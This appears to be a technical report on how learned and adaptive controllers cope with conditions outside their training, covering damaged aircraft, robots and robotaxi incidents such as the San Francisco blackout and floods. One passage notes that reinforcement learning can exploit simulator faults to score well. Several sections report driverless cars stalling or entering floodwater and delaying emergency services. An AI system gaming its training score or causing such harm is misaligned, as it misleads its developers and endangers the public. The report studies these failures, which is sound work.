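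In one example, two quantities must stay between 1 and 3, and four unknown coefficients determine the next value of each. At first, the only starting point known to be safe is (1, 1). The system moves from there to (1, 2), which rules out enough models to show that (2, 1), for instance, is also safe. A test from (2, 1) then identifies all four coefficients. A learner that had to choose all its tests in advance could not have identified them.

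For a linear system with *n* measured quantities, Ahmadi and colleagues give an algorithm that either finds the exact model in at most *n* tests or proves that safe learning is impossible. This version guarantees safety for only one time step after each test begins. In 100 random examples with four quantities, the algorithm always needed four tests.

However, the algorithm chooses a new starting point for each test, and a falling aircraft cannot return to the position it chooses. Someone also has to supply an initial set of models that includes one that matches the damaged aircraft. If the damage is worse than that set allows, the safety guarantee no longer holds, as in robust control.

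An earlier simulation study, *When Your Robot Breaks*, describes software for controlling a damaged aircraft. When the software detects a large prediction error, it learns the difference between the old model and the aircraft's new behaviour. For each movement, it weighs the information it expects to gain against the probability of returning to a safe region around the flight path. It favours control movements and states unlike those it has already recorded. The software took 0.1 seconds to choose suitable movements and regained control of the simulated aircraft in seconds, whereas an earlier method had taken 66 seconds to adapt a damaged robot.

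However, the safety calculation relies on the model that the software is still correcting, and it assumes that the size of the model's errors is known. That assumption is least likely to be true just after severe damage.

*Generalized Information Gathering Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) extends these ideas into a general framework in which a machine plans with its current model, takes one action, observes the result and updates the model. The unknown numbers in the equations may change over time, but the form of the equations must be known, and a torn wing could add an effect for which they have no term. *Self-Adaptive Learning and Model Predictive Control for Tracking Unknown Dynamics* (2026) extends the ideas to behaviour that switches unpredictably, with a performance guarantee that depends on how often the switches happen. However, the robot in that paper learns how a target moves,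 which is safer than learning how its own body moves.

### What has to survive the damage

All these methods need working sensors. If a faulty position sensor reported twice the real aileron movement, the software would estimate half the real aileron effect, which would look just like aileron damage. The computers also need power and intact wiring.

The aircraft also needs spare control for test movements. Nguyen's simulated airliner with the broken wing had less than 8 degrees of aileron left in one direction, and a test movement of 6 degrees would use most of that, leaving little if a gust hit. Each test is also slow if the crew can steer only with the engines, as on United 232.

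The time available to learn a new model varies widely. Flight 32 remained stable, so its crew could work through their procedures first. In the Learn-to-Fly roll test, the team originally aimed for an instability that would double any disturbance every half second. At that rate, an error of 1 degree grows to 32 degrees in 2.5 seconds. A program that needs several seconds of data can therefore help only if another controller keeps the aircraft flying in the meantime.

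## How learned controllers fail outside their training conditions

Working out in flight how a damaged aircraft responds to its controls takes time. A learned controller does most of its learning beforehand, so it can respond at once. Gu, Chitta and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning*, tested simulated driving controllers that turned measurements into commands in less than 2 milliseconds. But training gives little assurance that a fast response will be the right one in conditions the training did not include.

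Engineers train a learned controller, called a policy, in two main ways. In imitation learning, a network learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. In reinforcement learning, the network tries actions, usually in a simulator, and an algorithm adjusts it to favour those that earn a higher score.

### Outputs where there were no data

Disagreement between networks can indicate novelty because training controls a network's output only where there are data. Elsewhere, the output depends largely on how the network is built.

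Many networks are made of units whose output stays at zero up to a threshold and then rises in a straight line, so the network's output is also made of straight pieces. Lee and Yu (2026), in *PRISM*, point out that such a network cannot exactly represent the product of two quantities, although the equations of a moving body contain many such products.

The ailerons' effect, for example, is roughly proportional to the square of the airspeed. Suppose a network has learned this relationship almost perfectly from flights at 80% to 120% of normal speed, and that its output continues in a straight line below that range. At 70% of normal speed, it would estimate the ailerons' effect as 0.48 of normal, close to the true figure of 0.49. At half speed it would give 0.16 instead of 0.25. At 40% it would give zero, and below that it would imply that the ailerons worked backwards. The error might not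 even grow this gradually, because another network could fit the same data equally well but have an output that bends sharply at 75%.

### How small errors grow

A controller's actions help determine which situations it meets next. If a network trained to imitate a careful driver drifts towards the kerb, it reaches positions the driver was rarely in. Its training data contain few examples of how to get back, so its next error is likely to be larger.

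In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell of Carnegie Mellon University proved a limit on how much worse a network that imitates an expert can perform than the expert. Let ε be the probability that the network chooses a different action from the expert in situations that the expert reaches. If each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, the network's expected total penalty over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. The bound grows with the square of T because a mistake can happen at any step and can spoil all the steps after it.

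Suppose a controller makes ten decisions a second and errs once in 10,000 decisions. A one-minute drive has 600 steps. If each mistake affected only its own step, the drive would contain 0.06 bad steps on average. The bound allows up to 36. A controller that never recovered from its first mistake would average about 18 bad steps in a one-minute drive and about 69 in a two-minute drive, so doubling the length would nearly quadruple the number of bad steps.

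Errors can compound in this way even on a road that never changes. In new conditions, the error rate may be higher than one in 10,000 from the first step. Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon later proposed letting the network drive, asking the expert what to do in the situations it reaches, and adding the answers to the training data. This reduces compounding where the expert can recover from a mistake, but it covers only situations that arose during training.

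Prediction errors also compound. Gu and colleagues trained models to predict a car's movement, and the best was off by 0.7 centimetres after a tenth of a second. When they fed its predictions back into it to predict a full second ahead, the final error was 20.6 centimetres, about 29 times as large.

### Learning a simulator's faults

Reinforcement learning finds whatever scores well in the simulator, including behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong.

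Suppose the simulator in the roll example uses the healthy aircraft's equation, dp/dt = −2p + 10u, and leaves out all delays. If the score rewards close tracking, stronger feedback always scores better, so training might raise the feedback gain from 0.4 to 4. With that gain, the delay margin is only about 0.04 seconds. The sensor and actuator delays that Grondman's team measured on their Citation add up to about 0.13 seconds, so a controller with an excellent score would make an aircraft with those delays unstable.

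Gu and colleagues found signs of this problem in driving. They trained controllers inside three learned models of a car, then tested them in a more detailed simulator. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, predicted the car's movement best, but the controller trained inside it steered least smoothly on a dry track. The changes between its successive steering commands were more than four times as large as those of a controller trained inside a model with built-in tyre physics. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning had exploited small faults in the transformer's predictions, but they did not test this explanation.

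### From asphalt to ice

Gu and colleagues also measured what happens when training leaves out a condition. A person drove for eight hours in BeamNG, a detailed but slow driving simulator, half the time on asphalt and half on a mixture of asphalt and ice. The researchers trained models on this record and used them in place of BeamNG to train controllers, which raised the training speed from about 2 steps a second to about 6,000. They then tested the controllers in BeamNG on a lap of a 2.8-kilometre track with seven patches of ice, and recorded how far each one got before the car spun.

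| Model used for training | Surfaces in training | Share of the lap completed (mean and standard deviation, 10 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Tyre physics | Asphalt | 29.6% ± 26.1 |
| Tyre physics with a learned correction | Asphalt | 40.4% ± 22.3 |
| Tyre physics with a learned correction | Asphalt and ice | 83.4% ± 15.4 |
| Transformer | Asphalt | 19.0% ± 18.5 |
| Transformer | Asphalt and ice | 58.7% ± 12.7 |

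Removing ice from training cut the distance by about half for one type of controller and by two thirds for the other. Chance variation between the ten runs can't explain differences this large, but the runs don't show how much the results would change if the researchers repeated the training. Built-in physics did not make up for the lack of ice in training.

The study is also good evidence for broad training. The controllers received only the car's current motion, with no record of the last few seconds, yet the better one, whose broader training had prepared it for ice, still completed most of the lap.

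Telling the controller which surface it was on made it perform worse. With a correct label, the better controller completed only 28.8% of the lap. Gu and colleagues think the label tied the controller's behaviour to the training model's imperfect version of ice, whereas a controller without the label had to respond to the car's actual sideways movement and rotation.

Even controllers trained on ice were unreliable. In another test, the road turned icy three seconds into scenes with turns, and they succeeded in only 39% and 19.5% of cases.

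### Training over a range of conditions

The usual way to broaden training is domain randomisation. For each simulated run, the software draws quantities such as friction, mass and motor strength at random from ranges the engineers choose. A single policy then has to work across these ranges, much as a robust control law has to work for every plant in its set.

Lee and Yu tested simulated humanoid robots slightly outside their training ranges, changing friction, body mass or the load the robot carried, one at a time. They compared an ordinary network with their own design, PRISM, whose first layer multiplies signals so that the network doesn't have to approximate products with straight-line segments. On flat ground, the ordinary network kept the robot upright for a full minute in 78.3% of trials, and PRISM did so in 92.3%. On rough ground, in 20-second trials, the ordinary network kept it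 upright in 80.0% and PRISM in 87.1%.

An ordinary network can therefore remain useful just outside its training range. PRISM's advantage may also come from better control in general rather than greater resistance to change. In a separate test, a humanoid copied recorded movements on a floor with a fifth of the normal friction. Its tracking error rose by 43% with the original network and by 47% with PRISM, though PRISM was still more accurate. That comparison used only one training run for each network.

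Wider training ranges can make a policy too cautious, for example when it must suit both very heavy and very light robots. Random sampling also means that much of the training covers conditions the policy already handles well.

### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training concentrates on the policy's weaknesses. In one version, a second network learns to push the robot in ways that make the policy fail, while the policy learns to withstand those pushes. This training can become unstable or produce an overcautious policy.

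Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, use a milder adversary. Their method, RAPO, starts with a set of simulators with different physical properties and estimates how well the policy does in each. It then chooses the simulators with weights proportional to

ρₖ·exp(−βhₖ)

Here ρₖ is the original weight of simulator *k*, hₖ is the policy's expected score in it, and β sets how strongly training favours hard cases. Suppose three simulators start with equal weights and the policy scores 10, 8 and 4 in them. With β = 0.5, their shares of the training become about 4%, 11% and 84%. The method limits how far the weights can move from their starting values, so that one extreme simulator doesn't dominate the training. A second network shifts training towards worse possible outcomes of each individual action.

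Kim and Sreenath tested RAPO on a simulated quadrotor carrying a load on a flexible cable. Training covered loads of up to 0.25 kilograms and cables of up to 0.5 metres. The test doubled both limits, to 0.5 kilograms and 1 metre, and the range of the random pushes.

| Training method | Error within the trained range | Error beyond it | Crashes beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
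| Domain randomisation | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| Training on the worst-scoring cases | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| A rival network that pushes | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

The error figures leave out the flights that crashed, which makes the methods that crashed most look better than they were. The crash rates are also less certain than they look. Kim and Sreenath say each rate comes from 20 flights, but rates of 12% and 16% would then mean 2.4 and 3.2 crashes. If RAPO had no crashes in 20 flights, its true crash rate could still be as high as about 14%.

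RAPO has by far the best result in the table, and it loses almost no performance within the trained range. In a simulated two-legged walker, it also held up best when mass, friction or motor strength went well outside 80% to 120% of normal. But all these tests extended quantities that the researchers had already chosen to vary. None introduced a different kind of change, such as cutting the cable or removing a rotor.

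### Inferring conditions from recent history

A policy that can identify its current conditions can do better than one that compromises across all conditions. A robot that pushes off and moves less than expected is probably on a slippery floor or carrying a heavy load, and the last half-second of movement may show which.

Rapid Motor Adaptation, which Ashish Kumar and colleagues published in 2021, made this approach well known. They first trained a walking policy in simulation, giving it the true friction, load and motor strength compressed into a short list of numbers. A real robot can't measure those quantities directly, so they trained a second network to estimate the list from the robot's recent movements and commands. On the real robot, the second network kept updating the estimate while the policy's weights stayed fixed.

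Neural-Fly, a 2022 drone controller from the California Institute of Technology, combined learning with adaptive control. A neural network learned a set of patterns that the forces on a drone follow in different winds, using about 12 minutes of flight data. During flight, an adaptive law changed only how much of each pattern the controller used. The drone flew accurately in winds stronger than any in the training data.

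Later systems extended the idea from changed conditions to different machines. Gu and colleagues name three from 2025 that use recent history: RAPTOR for quadrotors, LocoFormer for walking robots, and SPARC, which drove 100 unfamiliar cars in a racing game. They are more general but slow to train. SPARC took six days and LocoFormer about seven.

Guo and Gao (2025), in *Generalized Locomotion in Out-of-distribution Conditions with Robust Transformer*, tested this approach on damage. They trained a simulated six-legged robot on normal walking and on the failure of three joint motors, one at a time. They then disabled each of the other nine thigh and calf motors in turn. With their version of Rapid Motor Adaptation, the robot stayed upright for the full 20 seconds in only two of the nine tests. With their own network, ROLT, it did so in all nine and covered about 12.5 to 16 metres.

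ROLT also takes recent history as input, so history alone doesn't explain the difference. It uses the same controller for every leg, so what it learns about a failed joint on one leg can apply to the others. When each leg had a fixed label, which let the network treat the legs differently, the robot stayed up with only five of the nine failures.

The comparison puts Rapid Motor Adaptation at a disadvantage, because it was designed to be trained across a broad range of conditions. The comparison still shows that a system for inferring conditions may not identify a familiar fault in a new place.

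Guo and Gao also corrupted the map that a four-legged robot used to judge the height of the ground. An ordinary network and Rapid Motor Adaptation had trained with random errors in the map, but they did poorly when the errors were larger than in training. ROLT had trained with a perfect map, but with parts of its network randomly switched off. It coped better with random errors and with whole sections of the map being misplaced, probably because it had learned not to depend on any single signal.

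### More of the same, or a new kind of change

The tests so far differ in how far they depart from the training distribution. Some use a heavier load or a more slippery floor than the controller met in training. Others use a type of fault that was included in training but change its location, such as a failed joint on a different leg. Others add an effect that never varied in training.

Suppose engineers trained a policy for the aircraft in the roll example by varying the ailerons' effect *b* between 5 and 15, but never included the steady push of a lopsided wing. The policy infers *b* from recent flight and applies

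u = (−4p + 6r)/b

Even if it correctly infers that *b* is now 5, the damaged aircraft obeys

dp/dt = −6p + 6r + 1

The aircraft settles at a roll rate 1/6 of a radian a second above the command, so with no command it rolls at about 9.5 degrees a second. That is slower than the 14 degrees a second under the original fixed gains, but the aircraft still turns over. Inferring *b* more accurately wouldn't help, because the policy can't represent the push. If the engineers had also varied the push during training, the policy could have learned to correct for it.

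Real networks are less tidy than this formula, and some cope with a new kind of change. Guo and Gao trained ROLT in simulation with one limping leg and put it, unchanged, on a real four-legged Unitree Go1. They recorded how far the robot walked in 10 seconds:

| Change | ROLT | Rapid Motor Adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| One leg weakened and a hind leg partly tied | 2.8 m | 0.0 m |
| A heavy box tied to one hind leg | 1.5 m | 0.4 m |
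| Roller skates on both front feet | 4.8 m | 1.2 m |

The leg failures resemble the limp in training, but the box and the skates do not. ROLT's success with them is a small piece of counter-evidence. The robot kept its balance and moved forward, though it dragged the box only 1.5 metres. ROLT may have succeeded because the skates and the limp call for similar corrections, such as putting more weight on the sound legs. If so, a policy can handle some new kinds of change with responses it already has.

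### Adding an adaptive loop to a trained policy

Since training can't cover every situation, some engineers add a simple adaptive controller that works without a model. *Planning for Change* (Saxena, Fierro and Scheinker, 2026) does this for a simulated robot arm. A trained policy moves the arm to an object, and a method called bounded extremum seeking takes over once the gripper touches it.

Extremum seeking makes each movement command oscillate according to

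u = √(αω)·cos(ωt + kJ)

J is the distance from the object to its goal, ω sets the speed of the oscillation, and α and *k* set its strength. While J is falling, the term kJ slows the oscillation, so the arm spends longer on helpful movements. While J is rising, the oscillation speeds up, so unhelpful movements end sooner. Over many cycles, the object drifts towards its goal.

The average drift depends on the square of the control's effect, so it goes in the right direction even if the control works backwards. This is attractive because both incremental inversion and the standard adaptive law failed when the ailerons were reversed. But the oscillation has to be fast compared with everything else, which would be difficult with slow aileron motors on an aircraft that is already rolling over.

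Saxena and colleagues trained the policy to push a block across a table with a friction coefficient of 1.0, then tested it on a table with patches of 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. The policy alone lost contact with the block on the roughest patch. Extremum seeking alone could not find a useful direction to start pushing and sent the block off the table. The two methods combined moved the block to the goal. They also followed a goal that moved in a small circle, although the policy had been trained only with fixed goals.

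This division of labour is sensible because the policy supplies skills that the simple loop could hardly discover, and the loop corrects for changes that training didn't include. However, the evidence is thin, since the paper shows example paths without success rates. The system also switches only once, so if the gripper loses the block later, the trained policy doesn't take over again to find it.

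### Vision-language-action models and the value of a retreat

Vision-language-action models are networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot actions. They train on large, varied datasets, so fewer situations should be new to them. However, *Toward Unified Robot Learning*, a survey by Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues (2026), still lists operation outside the training distribution among the field's open problems.

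In LIBERO-Plus (2025), Senyu Fei and colleagues tested learned controllers on simulated household tasks altered in seven ways, including the camera's position, the lighting and the wording of the instruction. Success fell from about 95% to below 30% after modest changes to the camera's position or the robot's starting pose. Rewording the instruction did little harm, but further tests suggested that this was because the controllers largely ignored it. Their high scores on the original tasks partly reflected familiarity with one arrangement of the scene.

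One remedy is to watch for trouble and let a second controller take over briefly. Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, tested whether the second controller needs to be sophisticated. They ran π0.5, a vision-language-action model, on four simulated tasks. When the arm stalled, a small network trained on successful rescues took control for 40 steps, then returned it to π0.5.

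The learned corrector clearly helped on only one task, hitting a block with a hammer, where it raised the success rate by 13.5 percentage points. The researchers detected no gain on the other three. They also repeated attempts from the same starting scene without any correction, because the model's choices are partly random. For every 100 hammering attempts, of which 54 originally succeeded, the results were roughly:

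| Second attempt | Failures that became successes | Successes that became failures | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Learned corrector | 29 | 16 | 13.5 |

About two thirds of the apparent rescues would therefore have happened anyway. Counting only rescued failures would have greatly overstated the corrector's value.

The simpler alternative was a script that moved the arm back to its position 120 steps earlier and let the model try again. It raised success by 14.9 points when the same stall detector triggered it and by 15.3 points when a simple timer did. Sheng and colleagues found no difference between the script and the learned corrector, but their results were too imprecise to show that the two were equivalent. Pausing the arm had no comparable effect, so moving it back seems to matter. They calculated that resetting the whole scene after a failure and starting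 again would raise success by about 20 points, but few robots can put every object back where it was.

The result doesn't show that learned recovery is useless in general, because the corrector read only the arm's joint angles and had no camera. The researchers also didn't deliberately make the scenes unfamiliar, so they tested recovery from ordinary failures rather than from a new kind of change. Still, it is fair to expect a learned recovery system to outperform a retreat before crediting it with understanding what went wrong.

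Retreating can also do harm. On one of the other tasks, it spoiled more successful attempts than simple repetition did. An aircraft that has lost part of its wing may have no earlier state to return to.

### Recoveries learned in simulation

The case for learned recovery is strongest in emergencies that leave no time to experiment. A learning algorithm can use thousands of simulated crashes to search for responses that no operator would have time to find during a real fall.

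Robertson and Manghwani studied a simulated quadcopter that a gust had flipped over. Its built-in controller could not restore stable flight from some positions, even from a great height. They trained a recovery policy, starting each practice run with the quadcopter in a dangerous position and high enough for several attempts. As the policy improved, recovery took less time and height.

The program found two kinds of recovery. One turned the quadcopter upright. The other, for when the quadcopter was already almost upside down, completed the flip and reversed the rotors so that it could fly inverted. This was quicker and lost less height, and the quadcopter could then climb upside down until it had room to turn over. A planner chose between the two based on the available height, because a full turn close to the ground would end in a crash.

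Robertson and Manghwani argue that an operator would be unlikely to discover such counterintuitive actions before losing the vehicle. That is plausible for someone who has never practised them. But Robertson and Manghwani also report that a highly skilled pilot flying by hand can save a flipped quadcopter in many cases, and aerobatic pilots already fly upside down. The program's advantage was that it had rehearsed thousands of times, and a pilot could get some of the same practice in a good simulator.

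The fast simulator used to speed up those rehearsals could not simulate wind, although a gust was the researchers' main example of what might flip a quadcopter over. Starting each run after the flip avoided part of that problem, because the policy didn't need information about the cause. But if the gust continued during a real recovery, the policy would have had no training in wind.

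## Stopping, asking for help and handing over control

Engineers who cannot predict what a learned controller will do in unfamiliar conditions can still limit the harm by giving the vehicle a fallback, a simpler and safer behaviour for when it cannot continue normally. The vehicle may switch to a simpler controller, stop, ask a person a question or hand over control to them. Each fallback depends on something that an unanticipated situation can also make unavailable.

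### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, pairs a high-performance controller that is too complex to verify fully with a simpler one that performs less well. Engineers can prove that the simple controller can recover the vehicle from any state within a certain region without breaking a safety limit. A monitor repeatedly checks whether the complex controller's next command could take the vehicle out of that region, and switches to the simple controller if it could. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose backup control program used the older, well-tried control laws of the 747.

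In the roll example, suppose the aircraft must never bank beyond 60 degrees, and the simple controller stops a roll by holding the ailerons at −0.3 radians. If the healthy aircraft is rolling at 0.5 radians per second, the simple controller stops the roll in 0.14 seconds, during which the aircraft banks 2 more degrees. At that roll rate, the monitor can leave the complex controller in charge until the bank angle reaches 58 degrees.

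After the damage, the same aileron deflection has half its previous effect, and the lopsided wing pushes against it. Stopping the roll now takes 0.55 seconds, during which the aircraft rolls another 6.5 degrees. It therefore banks to more than 64 degrees, even though the monitor and the simple controller both worked as designed.

Simplex therefore protects well against strange behaviour by the complex software, but less well against changes in the aircraft, because it relies on accurate sensors and on the model used to calculate the safe region still describing the aircraft. Engineers can calculate a region that allows for a range of damage, but this region is smaller, so the monitor interrupts flights more often when the aircraft is undamaged.

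### Stopping in a safe place

Unlike an aircraft in flight, a car can stop. SAE International, the engineering body that defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a car should reach when it cannot finish a trip. A Level 4 car must reach this state without a person's help, while a Level 3 car may rely on a person to take over.

The definition leaves open how safe the stop has to be. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith says the definition should include a minimum standard. He says a car that simply pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in Level 3.

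Stopping is safe only if the car can still recognise a suitable place and get there, and if nobody will need it to move. A car that stops in front of a fire engine, rather than on a quiet street, fails the second condition.

### Returning control to a person

Handing over control assumes the person is paying attention, understands what the automation has been doing, has time to act and still has the necessary skill. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation undermines these conditions. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the operator with those they cannot work out how to automate. The operator then has to handle rare, difficult cases without the practice routine work used to provide.

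Bainbridge, writing mainly about industrial plants, noted that people cannot watch attentively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens, and that they recall knowledge less readily if they seldom use it. The first operators of an automated plant may cope because they once ran it by hand, but their successors will lack that experience. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training. Simulators help only partly, because they cannot reproduce unknown faults.

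Her paper is an argument rather than an experiment, but Air France 447 fits it well as a failed handover. Cars have a similar problem. According to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from IIHS, a research institute that American insurers fund, the monotony of supervising partial automation can make drivers less attentive, and many drivers trust the technology too much.

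### Asking a remote person

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver to take over. They can send a question to a remote agent, who gives advice but does not drive. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars (Waymo, 2026). Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of the agents work in the United States and half in the Philippines.

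This arrangement assumes that the connection works, an agent is free, and the agent can see enough to answer. The car also has to follow good advice and reject bad advice. Senator Markey's office (2026) questioned seven companies, and all claimed their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The office says a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this. Smith raises the opposite possibility, that a car might refuse all of an agent's suggestions.

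### San Francisco's power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes, however, a car requested confirmation from an agent before proceeding. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog that delayed the answers.

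Waymo (2026) later filed a timeline with California's utilities regulator. Some signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the requests began to far exceed their usual number, and at about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended its service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself.

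Those figures don't show how often dark traffic signals caused the cars to stop, because some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. They also count stops rather than cars. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, appears to confuse the two when it refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its description of a hearing on the event. It also reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars.

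The city's records show more of the effect on other people. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also filed on behalf of the city's emergency services, lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold.

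Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Ending the rides did not clear the streets, presumably because cars returning to their depots still had to cross intersections where the traffic lights were out. The city admits it cannot fully separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut, but it thinks its staff were too busy to record every incident.

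A poor connection may have made the delays worse. In an early statement, quoted in a local news report that LightSource reposted, Waymo blamed both the scale of the outage and its effect on local connectivity. The later filing mentions only the number of requests.

### Why the queue overflowed

Waymo's published figures don't show how often its cars request help, so the rates in this example are invented. Suppose 800 cars each send one request every ten hours, and an agent takes 30 seconds to answer. That makes 80 requests an hour, or 40 minutes of work, which is less than one agent can do. If the requests are independent, the hourly total will usually vary by only about 9 either way. A company with 20 agents would have thirty times the capacity it normally needs.

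Then the power fails, and each car meets a doubtful signal every ten minutes. The 800 cars send 4,800 requests an hour, but 20 agents can answer only 2,400.

The queue levels off because a waiting car sends no new requests. If *n* cars are stopped, the others send (800 − n)/10 requests a minute, and the agents answer 40. These rates balance when *n* is 400. Half the fleet is then stopped at any moment, and each car waits about ten minutes for an answer. The queue gets close to that level within half an hour.

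| Situation | How often each moving car asks | Requests an hour if all cars are moving | Agents needed | Result with 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | Every 10 hours | 80 | 1 | Almost no waiting |
| Power cut | Every 10 minutes | 4,800 | 40 | About 400 cars stopped |
| Power cut, with fewer questions | Every hour | 800 | 7 | Almost no waiting |

Companies can share a small staff among many cars only if the cars get into difficulty at different times. If an unfamiliar condition affects the whole fleet at once, even a large reserve of staff may not be enough. Real queues can be worse than this one because stalled cars hold up other traffic. Smith noticed in pictures of the power cut that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents may need to free the cars in a particular order.

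As its main fix, Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and lets them cross dark signals with fewer requests for help. It also added an alert for sudden increases in requests. In the example, cutting requests to one per car per hour would work better than doubling the staff. But the label helps only with blackouts, and the next condition to affect a whole fleet may need a different one.

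The power cut can hardly be called unforeseen. Waymo had planned specifically for dark signals, and Smith describes the conditions as unusual but still foreseeable. The hotline that was overloaded had also had problems before. According to SFMTA, dispatchers called it five times on 8 June 2025 without an effective response. Waymo had apparently not planned for so many doubtful signals and so many cars at once, which is a failure of emergency planning more than of the cars' ability to recognise a new situation. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) quotes the engineer Philip Koopman, who thinks regulators should now require proof that companies can handle an earthquake.

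### Cars in floodwater

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, records that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The car ended up in a flow of water, and KSAT's *Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road* (2026) reported the next day that nobody had yet recovered it.

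The car had therefore noticed the danger but made the wrong decision. Flooded roads are also a familiar hazard. The US National Weather Service has long warned drivers not to enter them, and people often drown after ignoring that advice.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles but did not have to bring them into a workshop, because it could change their operating rules remotely. The interim fix kept cars off faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter dated 11 May, notes that Waymo was still developing the final remedy.

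Later that month, a storm flooded parts of Atlanta before the weather service had issued a flash-flood advisory. AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes a ride in which the car got stuck three times. Under a bridge, other drivers were getting through in the left lane, but the Waymo took the right lane, where the water was deeper. Remote agents had to reverse it out of the water twice. The interim fix is weak because it depends on someone predicting the flood. When the newspaper asked how a car would respond to a flood from a burst water main, Waymo did not answer.

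On 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco. Waymo had been watching the storm for hours and had reduced the number of cars in service, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Even so, the mayor counted at least five stuck in the floodwater. Remote staff took half an hour to move one of them into the right lane.

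These incidents show that the wider problem remained, though they don't prove that the recalled defect had returned. The recall concerned cars that drove into water on faster roads, whereas Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes cars that seemingly couldn't or wouldn't cross water on city streets. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended its Bay Area service five days later, before another storm arrived. That is a sensible precaution for a taxi company, but it relies on a forecast and on the city being able to manage without the cars.

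### Smoke, roadworks and a fleet that stopped

On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into heavy smoke that hid a fire scene. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the car braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped. A remote worker then guided it backwards out of the scene. Remote help worked with a single car in trouble, but it came only after the car had entered the scene.

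Smoke near a fire is foreseeable, but the software might not detect or respond to it, so this case is closer to an unanticipated situation than the dark traffic lights are. Firefighters had not yet placed cones, which might have warned the car. Zoox recalled all 105 vehicles and updated their software on 15 July. It had found no other such event, but with so few cars, a period without another one would be weak evidence that the fix worked.

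Roadworks are much more common. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, filed in July 2026, concerns Waymo cars that might drive at speed into freeway construction zones because they fail to recognise the zone or give too much priority to avoiding other hazards. In November, California barred Waymo from its freeways after incidents involving construction sites and emergency vehicles. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes these incidents as ongoing, which suggests that the July recall had not solved the whole problem.

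On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China. At least 100 were affected, according to a traffic officer cited by Reuters (2026), and the police attributed the event to a system failure. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reports no injuries, but passengers waited for hours and videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of the stopped cars.

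Baidu's customer service blamed the network, according to EVMagz, but the company had not confirmed this. Without a known cause, we can't judge whether Baidu should have foreseen the fault or whether any repair has worked. But the fallback was plainly inadequate, since some cars stopped on elevated highways. A shared fault can trigger the same fallback in every car, and a stop that is fairly safe for one car may be dangerous when a hundred cars stop at once.

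### Crash rates on ordinary roads

The same technology has a good record in ordinary driving. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. Per mile, Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police.

The comparison covers about 50 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Allowing for chance variation in a count of 64, Waymo's rate was roughly 60% to 76% lower. IIHS also reports 81% fewer injury crashes. Waymo's rate was only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where its cars drove few miles.

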